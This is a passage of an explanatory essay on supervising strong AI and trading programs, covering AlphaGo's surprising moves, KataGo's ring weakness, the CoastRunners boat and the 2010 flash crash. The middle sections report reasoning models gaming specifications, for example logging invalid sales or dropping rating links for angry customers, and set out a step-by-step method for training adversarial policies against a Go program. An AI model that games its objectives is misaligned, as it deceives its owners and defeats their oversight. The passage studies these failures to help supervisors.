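The figure of 1 in 10,000 makes the event sound rarer than it is. It is the probability of one particular move, and a Go position has about 250 legal moves, most of which no expert would consider. If every one of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000, they would add up to 2.5%, so the chance that a human plays some move this unlikely could be as high as 2.5% per turn. An alarm that went off whenever a move had a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less might sound far more often than once in 10,000 moves.

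Later opinion of the move was very favourable. Fan Hui wrote that it cast an invisible net across the board and was one of two moves from the match sure to go down in Go history. Silver says it is now part of Go knowledge. In a quote on DeepMind's website, Lee says he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Lee's praise is less likely to be self-interested than Silver's, because Silver worked on AlphaGo and Lee lost to it.

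AlphaGo's win does not prove that move 37 was the best one available. The game continued for another 174 moves, and An Younggil, who called Lee's reply to move 37 exquisite, thought control shifted several times before the endgame, though Lee said he never felt ahead.

### Move 78 in game four

Three days later, Lee played White again. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Then, at move 78, Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between two of the opponent's. The English-language commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, called it "really brilliant" and said it enabled Lee to win.

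Hassabis posted during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79 but "thought" it was doing well until move 87. He then clarified that by "thought" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" on move 87 (WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reproduces the posts). AlphaGo had made four moves (79, 81, 83 and 85) before the estimate dropped.

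AlphaGo's strangest-looking moves came later still, from 87 to 101. David Ormerod of Go Game Guru regarded them as typical mistakes of programs with this kind of search. When every move seems to lose, a program that maximises its chance of winning may choose one that works only if the opponent blunders. The error was at move 79, but a spectator who judged by appearances would have placed it at move 87 or later. Even then, commentators wondered whether the baffling moves were mistakes or another unusual strategy that would eventually work, according to the match report *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

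Google gives Lee's wedge in game four the same probability as AlphaGo's move 37 in game two, 1 in 10,000. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a Go forum discussion, a contributor recalls an interview in which Hassabis gave a lower figure for Lee's move, and guesses that it came from the policy network. If the guess is right, the same mechanism explains both games. AlphaGo played its unlikely move in game two because the search ran enough simulations to show that the move was good, but in game four the search had hardly examined Lee's move before he played it.

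Once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo could search from the new position, but the danger may have been several moves further on. AlphaGo would examine a line that depends on two more moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each only about once in 100 million simulations. As the players make those moves, the search has less of the line left to find. This would explain why the estimate didn't fall until move 87, though DeepMind's posts during the game don't give a cause.

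Players on the forum also debated whether the wedge works against the best reply. Aja Huang of DeepMind said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness and that the new version kept Black's advantage after move 78. If so, Lee's move won only because AlphaGo answered it badly.

### Telling the two apart during play

After game two, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that when a strong program like AlphaGo seems to make a mistake, the onlooker has probably misjudged the move. Arbital reasons the same way about Deep Blue. After AlphaGo lost game four, Yudkowsky added that the loss had at least partly invalidated the piece. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few were actually stupid. He kept his original advice for chess, where programs had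 been far stronger than people for years.

For a program of this kind, a surprising move is only weak evidence of an error. Suppose, for illustration, that the program makes 10 errors in 1,000 moves, and that experts find half of the errors and 5% of the good moves strange. They will then find about 55 moves strange, made up of 5 errors and 50 good moves. A strange move has a 9% chance of being an error, compared with 1% for an average move, so a supervisor who stopped the program at every strange move would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

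The quickest check for a supervisor is the program's value estimate, which would have been rightly reassuring in the middle of game two but falsely reassuring at move 79 of game four. Game five shows how hard the estimate is to interpret. On move 58 AlphaGo let a group of its stones die, and people thought it had blundered again. Fan, in *Challenge Match*, found that the program's estimate had barely changed. It was 56% at move 26, above 70% by move 68 and 92% at move 144, and AlphaGo won. Fan thought the move was foolish by human standards and that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game, but he saw no sign of the confusion of game four. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, wrote only that an early move in game five looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one.

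At the time, a supervisor could not have known that the estimate was sound in game five and wrong in game four. The estimate comes largely from the same value network that guides the choice of moves, so an error in that network can affect both. A high estimate is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. A sudden drop is much better evidence of trouble, because it means the search has just found something it had missed, but in game four the drop came eight moves after the mistake.

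A supervisor could also let the program search for longer. In game two, a longer search would have strengthened the case for move 37 if it found no refutation. In game four, the time to do it was between Lee's move 78 and AlphaGo's answer, and even then it would have helped only if it reached the unlikely replies. To make this more likely, the supervisor can play out the program's expected line on the board and search again from a point several moves ahead, or reduce the influence of *P* so that the search spreads its simulations more evenly. The second method leaves fewer simulations for the plausible moves.

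A second program that is strong enough and has different weaknesses can catch errors the first cannot detect. In the example with 55 strange moves, suppose the second program flags 60% of the errors and 2% of the good moves. The chance that a move is an error then rises from 9% to 75% if the program flags it and falls to 4% if it doesn't. But if the second program shares most of the first one's weaknesses and flags only 10% of the errors, an unflagged move still has an 8.4% chance of being an error.

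Nobody outside DeepMind had a suitable second program in March 2016. Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten professionals of Lee's rank only with a handicap of four or five stones, so they could easily have misjudged both move 37 and move 79. AlphaGo Zero would have been strong enough a year later, but it came from the same team and used a similar design. Later attacks on Go programs also revealed weaknesses in even very strong ones.

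The low probability of Lee's move in game four was also a warning sign, available before AlphaGo replied. If the policy network gave the move a probability of 1 in 10,000, AlphaGo's search had hardly explored the resulting position, and its estimate of 70% deserved less trust than usual. An alarm based on unlikely moves by the opponent would have gone off at Lee's move 78 but not at AlphaGo's own move 37. It would go off constantly against weak players, because they often make unlikely moves. Lee was a strong player, and the commentators recognised the quality of his move far more readily than that of AlphaGo's. In trading, a similar alarm would warn of market conditions that were rare in the model's training data.

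### Surprise in later programs

DeepMind could watch AlphaGo Zero develop unfamiliar play from scratch. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver said that over 40 days of training the program discovered the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own sequences, which top players now study. A program that has found the usual move and then dropped it is less likely to be avoiding it out of ignorance. AlphaZero also discovered the most common human chess openings during self-play, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in 2017, so its knowledge overlapped with that of human players.

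Professionals soon had many more such moves to study. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on a game the program played against itself, Fan assures readers that White's 20th move is not a misprint. Baker and Fan (2017) write in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that by April 2017, players of all levels were trying new moves and often re-evaluating centuries of inherited knowledge.

*Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) tries to measure surprise in chess using 94,565 games containing about 7.7 million moves. It represents each move as a list of numbers and measures how far the move is from a weighted average of all the moves players had previously made in the same position. This distance shows how unusual a move is but not how good it is, so a terrible move that nobody had tried could score as high as a brilliant one. The method also needs earlier games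 that reached the same position, and these become scarce after the opening.

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) treats a chess puzzle as creative if it is counter-intuitive, novel and aesthetically pleasing. Human experts rated its computer-generated puzzles as more counter-intuitive than composed puzzles from books. An odd first move in a puzzle is no cause for worry because the solver can check it against the solution, but someone supervising a game in progress has no solution to consult.

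In poker, a strong move can look like a common beginner's error. The program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 with the help of "overbets", bets much larger than the pot. Its co-creator Noam Brown, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, says that people usually bet \$25 to \$100 into a pot of \$100, while Libratus would sometimes bet around \$10,000. Top players had avoided such bets because bad players make them for no reason. Brown explains that overbetting works only in the right situations and with the right balance of strong and weak hands. A single overbet therefore does not show whether a player is good or bad, but the pattern over many hands can. At the end of each day, the professionals received a log of every hand Libratus had held, but they still lost.

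These examples can't show how often strange moves are good, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being remarkable. One of them also raises the question of what "strong" means. In 2022 Meta built Diplodocus, a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. Playing Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built fleets and left its western border weak, relying on France not to attack. This worked very well on average. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta on a related program, thinks experienced players could improve their average results by copying the opening. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

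Dharna and colleagues attribute this to different goals. The program maximises its average result, whereas human experts keep a safety margin so that they do consistently well. Zijlstra can agree that a move gives a strong average result and still be right to reject it because it leaves him too little margin. A fund's owners may likewise reject a strategy that has the highest average profit but a small chance of ruin.

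## Surprising moves that are failures: misstated goals and hidden weaknesses

Suppose a fund's owners want good returns with almost no chance of ruin, but tell a program only to maximise average profit. If the program then takes ruinous risks, it has done what they asked. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. A program can also fail while pursuing the right objective. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and trained it to do so, but it still went wrong after Lee Sedol's move 78 in game four because it had a hidden weakness, a kind of situation that its training did not cover well enough.

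The score helps a supervisor tell these failures apart. A program that exploits a misstated goal scores well without doing what its designers intended. A hidden weakness eventually leads to a bad score, because the program loses the game or money, but the supervisor may get no warning.

### The boat that went round in circles

CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. Most people think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because its researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. They then trained a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, to play for points.

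OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

More practice would not have stopped the boat from circling. In an invented example, the course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, so a boat that hits them all and finishes earns 300 points. A boat that circles the lagoon every 10 seconds, earning 30 points per circle, reaches 300 after 100 seconds and keeps scoring. An agent that steers better will circle faster. Letting it look further ahead, which can help with a doubtful move in Go, would only confirm that circling earns more points.

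DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as an example of reward shaping, which means giving extra rewards on the way to a goal to make it easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest scheme of that kind, the designer gives each position on the course a value Φ, such as the percentage of the course completed, and rewards each step by the change in that value:

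*F* = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

A boat that moves from 40% to 45% of the way through the course gains 5 points, and loses them if it turns back. The changes over a full circle add up to zero, so circling in the lagoon gains no points.

OpenAI suggested other remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players or giving it occasional human feedback. Imitation would probably have worked, since nearly all people try to finish the race, but it would also make discoveries like AlphaGo's move 37 unlikely. Human feedback depends on someone watching the boat, because the score alone looks excellent. A person can see within a minute that the boat isn't racing.

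### Language models that exploit their instructions

A chess program like Deep Blue can pursue its objective only by making legal moves, which is how its designers want it to win. A language model that plays by sending commands to a computer may be able to do more than move pieces. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of option outside the board. In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research told reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem in text before answering) to beat a strong chess engine. Some exploited the set-up of the task instead of outplaying the engine. Palisade had told them to win, but not that they should do it by playing better chess.

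Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, point out that the chess study and a similar one on tic-tac-toe each covered a single toy setting. They built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a model works in sales on the last day of the quarter. Its valid sales fall short of its quota, and its emails give it chances to record invalid ones, such as a sale that belongs to a colleague. In another, a customer-service model must send each customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measure whether it leaves out the link more often when the customer is angry.

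Every leading model they tested sometimes gamed the specification in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by between 32% and 170%. A rise of 170% would take a rate of 10% to 27%. On average, the increase was much larger in the programming settings (301%) than in the others (43%). One possible reason is that the models trained on many programming tasks, where they learned that passing a flawed test earns a reward.

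All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at both high and low reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Allowing a model to give up on an impossible task, or telling it not to use a particular exploit, made gaming much less frequent but did not eliminate it. A supervisor can also forbid only the particular exploits they have anticipated.

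These rates come from tasks that researchers designed to contain an exploit, so they don't show how often models game ordinary work. The exploits also needed little skill, so the study may have missed more complicated ones. Laboratories have released stronger models since. Still, the sales setting resembles one an AI trading agent could easily face. If sensible trades won't reach its owner's monthly profit target by the last day, the agent can still reach it by taking a risk the owner would have refused.

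### A trading strategy with rare large losses

Imagine that a firm lets a learning program choose between two strategies and rewards it for the average monthly return. The steady strategy earns 1% every month. The other sells insurance against a market crash. It earns 2% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 80% in the remaining month, so its average return is

0.99 × 2% − 0.01 × 80% = 1.18%

The program chooses to sell insurance because 1.18% is more than 1%. This is correct by the stated objective, but the owners leave their money in the fund, so each month's gain or loss applies to whatever the earlier months have left. Over a long period, the typical monthly growth factor is 1.02^0.99 × 0.20^0.01, or about 1.0035. The owners' money therefore grows about 0.35% a month, roughly a third as fast as with the steady strategy. After each crash, the fund needs a gain of 400% to recover.

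The objective also rewards larger positions, because average return rises in proportion to position size. If the program can borrow enough to increase its position by a quarter, the average rises to about 1.48% a month. A program that maximizes only the average will choose the larger position, even though the first crash would then wipe out the fund.

The supervisor gets no warning from the returns. The chance of three years without a crash is 70%, and in that case €100 million grows to about €204 million without a losing month, compared with €143 million under the steady strategy. If the crash comes in the following month, €41 million is left.

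An obvious fix is to subtract a heavy penalty for large losses from the objective. This works if the program's data include a crash. If the data cover only the three calm years, the penalty is always zero and the program chooses the same strategy as before. The firm has then stated the right goal, but its program has a hidden weakness. A backtest on those years would not reveal it either. A supervisor can find the danger without waiting for a crash by listing what the fund owns and owes and calculating what would happen if prices fell by, say, 30%.

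### An opponent trained to beat one program

In a game like Go, researchers can look for a hidden weakness by training an opponent to find it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and the researchers estimate that it surpasses the best human players once its search runs more than about 128 simulations per move. They produced an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to beat one particular program by exploiting its weaknesses. The training worked as follows:

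1. The attacker starts as a small network with random settings. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, meaning one that no longer learns.
2. Training uses only the attacker's own moves, so the attacker learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the attacker's search looks ahead to KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's network to predict the reply. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that its opponent plays as it does.
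4. A complete beginner would lose every game to the full program and learn little. The attacker therefore meets early, weak versions of KataGo first. Each time it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version, and later to KataGo with more and more search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed in positions that the scoring rules counted as a loss. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Human players would probably have agreed that KataGo was winning and removed the attacker's doomed stones before counting. But KataGo had trained under the stricter rules and the researchers had set it to use them, so passing early was a real mistake. When they added a rule to the program that prevented early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test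 games. The rule also created a new weakness, because passing is the only safe move in some positions.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a much more serious problem. A player in Go captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker builds a small group that looks doomed, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time until the attacker's 189th move. They think a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before the capture.

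This attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacker trained on about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and used about 14% as much computing power.

The attacker was very bad at Go in general. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in the two games recorded in *Human games*. On a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

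People can use the same idea. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, as a strong amateur. He studied the attacker's games and then, playing without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on the server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

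### Attempts to repair KataGo

David Wu, who created KataGo, responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. Five months later, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move. The extra training had not made it a better player overall, as its win rate against the unrepaired KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

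Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was Wu's method, which by then had been running for over a year. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker to find a weakness in KataGo, then training KataGo against that attacker. The third was a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods of points, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. The team therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

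| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's method, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's method, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Wu's method, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Wu's method, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
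| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which the rule against repeating a position prevented it from capturing a stone back. All the other attacks in the table used rings. These rings look only slightly different to a human player, and one defence works against all of them. The programs learned to handle the rings from their training but not rings in general.

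The defences did have some effect. The separate attacker in the table beat the nine-round program easily at low search but hardly ever at 4,096 simulations, and Tseng and colleagues could not improve it much with more training. Any fixed attack was easy to stop. But except in the case of the transformer, the attackers in the table needed only 5% to 26% of the computing power that had gone into the programs they beat. The nine-round program's extra safety also came with weaker play. It won only about a third of its games against the original KataGo, so a firm choosing between the two by head-to-head results would have picked the more vulnerable one.

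In 2024, another group published a program that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that it is stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and more resistant to the ring attack, but still vulnerable to some ring positions. They suggest training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or against a population of different opponents instead of copies of the same program.

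### Why millions of games did not reveal the weakness

Wu's explanation is that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape matters. When they changed the colour of one stone, breaking the ring but barely affecting the true state of the game, many KataGo versions' evaluations shifted dramatically.

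Self-play is bad at correcting such an error. Large rings are rare in normal games, so KataGo's training included few examples of them. When one did form, the opponent was a copy of the same program and also evaluated the ring as safe, so it had no reason to attack. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely common cause of the weakness, because the attack works on programs with different networks and developers.

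A rating doesn't reveal the problem, for a related reason. Suppose that rings decide one ordinary game in 100,000. Someone who watches 10,000 games has a 90% chance of never seeing this, and fixing the weakness would raise the program's win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. Against an opponent who aims for rings, the weakness appears in nearly every game. The researchers found that even in ten games the attacker lost, it had built a ring or come within a stone of completing one.

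The Elo scale also gives each player a single number, so if KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat novices, it predicts that KataGo will beat novices. The attacker does not fit on this scale because it beats KataGo but loses to a novice. The previous estimate that 300 straight wins would support a 99% win rate holds only if the next opponent resembles the earlier ones, so it does not apply to an opponent who has studied the program.

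This also happens outside Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The result comes from a single training run per program, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it shows that head-to-head results can miss a large difference in how exploitable programs are.

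A good record is therefore evidence of how a system performs under the conditions that produced it. If a trading system has been profitable for ten years in which prices moved little and no competitor tried to exploit it, its supervisor still knows little about how it would perform on a day with large price moves or against a hostile competitor. Before relying on the record, the supervisor has to check which conditions it covers and whether someone could profit by creating different ones.

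The checks that might have helped with AlphaGo's strange moves also work less well here. KataGo's value estimate was above 99% while it was being trapped. A second program would have helped only if it judged rings correctly, and people have since used the same attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Even the transformer, which the team deliberately built differently, had the same weakness. Buying a second trading model from another supplier may similarly add little protection if both suppliers trained on the same price history.

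More search helps to some extent. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move at 1,600 simulations, and at 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker learned to set deeper traps for opponents that searched further. In five positions from games in which KataGo used a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion. Extra computation helped KataGo because its objective was right. It would not help the boat in CoastRunners, whose objective was misstated, and in the experiments with language models, more reasoning came with slightly more gaming.

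A human supervisor would have been the best check on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues call a Go program "human-robust" if an ordinary skilled player could never take over some of its moves and consistently get a much better result. None of the defended programs met this standard, since an amateur can make the correct defensive move virtually every time. A supervisor can therefore be far weaker than the program overall and still correct its worst mistakes. Knowing when to step in is difficult, however, because the definition assumes that an all-knowing observer picks the moment, while a real supervisor sees a program that seems far ahead and almost certain to win. A supervisor could now watch for the rings, but that would not have caught the "gift" attack.

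### How much access an attacker needs

One objection is that Wang and colleagues had advantages that a real opponent would lack. They could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and could run its network on any position, though they did not read the network's internal parameters. Training the main attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, roughly three weeks on 100 powerful graphics processors. A rival trading firm normally has no copy of its competitor's program. It sees only the orders in the book, usually without knowing who sent them, and it risks money on every trade it makes to provoke a reaction.

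The experiments partly support this objection. An attacker trained on one version of KataGo often did much worse against another. Without further training, the main attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are remarkable for a novice-level player, since the best humans almost never beat these programs, but the attack is not a reliable way to win. Keeping a program private and changing it often should therefore make an attack harder.

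But only finding the weakness required this much access. Pelrine learned the idea from game records and used it against a program on a public server without access to its network. Other people did the same to FineArt, whose code is not public. Someone can therefore find a weakness in an open program and use it against a private one with the same kind of training. An AI trading agent built on a widely available language model is similarly exposed because anyone can test the model, although they would have to guess the owner's instructions and the software around it.

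Some attacks also take much less computation than the main one. The attacker that exploited passing took about 20 GPU-days to train, and a simple program that placed stones at random near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. Neither worked against KataGo with a moderate amount of search, so they matter mainly for systems that have to act without much time to calculate. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that needs no trained attacker to find situations in which game programs go wrong. Finding such a situation is easier than beating the program, because to win, an opponent must also be able to bring the situation about in play.

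The objection also applies only to deliberate attacks. A strategy can encounter new market conditions that no one created on purpose, and the strategy in the crash-insurance example fails without any opponent.

Unlike its rivals, a trading firm can freeze a copy of its own program, run it as often as it likes and train an attacker against it before putting the program to use. Researchers used this kind of test to find the ring weakness in KataGo, which had been in wide use for about three years, and they knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. But a trading firm has no exact copy of the market to test in. An attack that wins against the frozen program in Go also wins in a real game because the rules are the same, whereas an attack that succeeds in a simulated market may only be exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

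## Market events that no single program was written to produce

KataGo faces one opponent at a time, while a trading program shares its market with thousands of other programs that its owner can't inspect. Even a program with a well-stated goal and no hidden weakness may contribute to a crash that nobody wanted. Such a crash is an interaction effect, in which each program follows its own rules but together they produce a result that none of them was written to produce. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of systems in which people and algorithms interact, argues that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the people's behaviour alone or the machines' alone. After an interaction effect, an engineer who checks every program separately may find nothing to repair. The near-bankruptcy of Knight Capital, a US broker, in 2012 was different because its own software had malfunctioned.

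### Selling rules that trigger one another

Suppose a share trades at €50.00, and each sale of 10,000 shares lowers the price by €0.60 because it uses up the best offers to buy. Three funds own 10,000 shares each, and each has a program that limits losses by selling the whole holding at a set price. Program A sells at €49.50 or below, Program B at €49.00 and Program C at €48.50. A pension fund then sells 10,000 shares for reasons of its own:

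1. The pension fund's sale takes the price from €50.00 to €49.40.
2. That is below A's limit, so A sells and the price falls to €48.80.
3. That is below B's limit, so B sells and the price falls to €48.20.
4. That is below C's limit, so C sells and the price falls to €47.60.

The price has fallen by €2.40, four times as much as the pension fund's sale alone would have caused. If the pension fund had sold only 8,000 shares, the price would have stopped at €49.52 and none of the programs would have sold. Without Program A, the fall would have ended at €49.40.

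All three programs did what their owners wanted. C's supervisor could read all of its code and find only an instruction to sell at €48.50, and nothing to show that another trader's sale at €50.00 could trigger that sale. Someone who knew all three rules and the order book could predict the whole fall, but competing firms keep their rules secret and the order book changes constantly.

Cryptocurrency exchanges run rules like these on a large scale, automatically closing a customer's borrowed position once it has lost too much. On 10 October 2025, prices fell after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, and the exchanges closed more than \$19 billion of these positions within about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The news started the fall, but each forced sale could push the price towards the next customer's limit.

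### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices followed by a quick recovery. The best-known one hit US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Its executive summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), gives the following sequence of events in New York time.

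Traders had worried about Greek debt all day. Much of the trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of the buy orders waiting in its order book had dropped from nearly \$6 billion that morning to \$2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The regulators did not name the company, but CNN Money (2010) notes that other reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. The company's execution algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading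 with algorithms that also factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. Together, these firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They had built up about 3,300, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their risk. In those minutes they also traded heavily with everyone else, for a total of nearly 140,000 contracts. The execution algorithm set its selling rate by trading volume, so it sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheaper contracts and sold the matching shares, which pushed down the stock market too.

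With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators call this a "hot-potato" effect. The waiting buy orders had shrunk to about \$58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the last 12.75 points of the fall took about half a second, as several traders sold 1,100 contracts.

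At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the best offers to buy and sell were a quarter of a point apart, according to CME Group, and the price then climbed by more than 40 points. The mutual fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the price had begun to recover.

Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price moves so that staff could assess the situation. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official, reports that firms told investigators they didn't know whether prices were really falling so fast or their data were wrong, and many decided to trade less or stop. Some went back to manual trading but could handle only a few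 securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Each pause protected the firm that made it but left fewer buyers for everyone else. Procter & Gamble's share price was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later.

Some market makers had posted "stub quotes", offers to buy or sell at absurd prices, only to meet their duty to keep quoting. When no other offers remained, other traders' orders matched these, and some shares sold for one cent and others for \$100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 prices.

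Traders could easily have missed the danger beforehand. The E-Mini orders they could see, those close to the current price, stayed plentiful for most of the day, and the gap between the best buy and sell offers remained narrow. But Berman explains that buy orders in the full order book fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and, less than five minutes later, about 1,000.

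### Disputes over the cause

The data firm Nanex denied that the mutual fund's sale set off the crash. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarises Nanex's argument that the fund's algorithm waited for buyers to accept its offers, rather than selling to the buy orders already in the book, and made most of its sales after the price had reached its lowest point. Nanex blamed a flood of quotes and delays in the data feeds, combined with the bad news from Greece and other sales of E-Mini contracts.

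Berman accepts the facts about timing but does not think they matter. He argues that the order affected prices by changing other traders' behaviour over several minutes, so the fall did not have to coincide with the algorithm's own sales. He also reports that most firms supplying buy and sell offers for individual shares got their data directly from the exchanges and did not depend on the delayed public feeds. This is a good answer for the second part of the crash, in shares, but it is less relevant to the first part, in the E-Mini, and it relies on the firms' accounts of their own conduct.

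Researchers also disagree about the role of high-frequency traders in the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues, as summarised by Golub and colleagues, examined E-Mini trading records and concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the stock market, Berman found that 17 such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume that day, about their usual share. Roughly half of their orders waited in the book for other traders to accept, and the other half accepted orders already there. He therefore rejects claims that they caused the wave of selling or that they steadied prices.

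In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but his plea does not establish how much of the fall he caused.

Part of the dispute is about what "cause" means. In the example with three selling rules, the price would have stayed above €49 if either the pension fund's sale or Program A had been removed, so each was necessary but not sufficient for the fall. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton took this view of the 2010 crash in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), where he wrote that there was "no one culprit" and listed the news from Europe, the shortage of buyers and the large sale. If he is right, changing any of several programs could have prevented the crash, but none of those programs had a fault for its supervisors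 to find.

### Price spikes too fast for people

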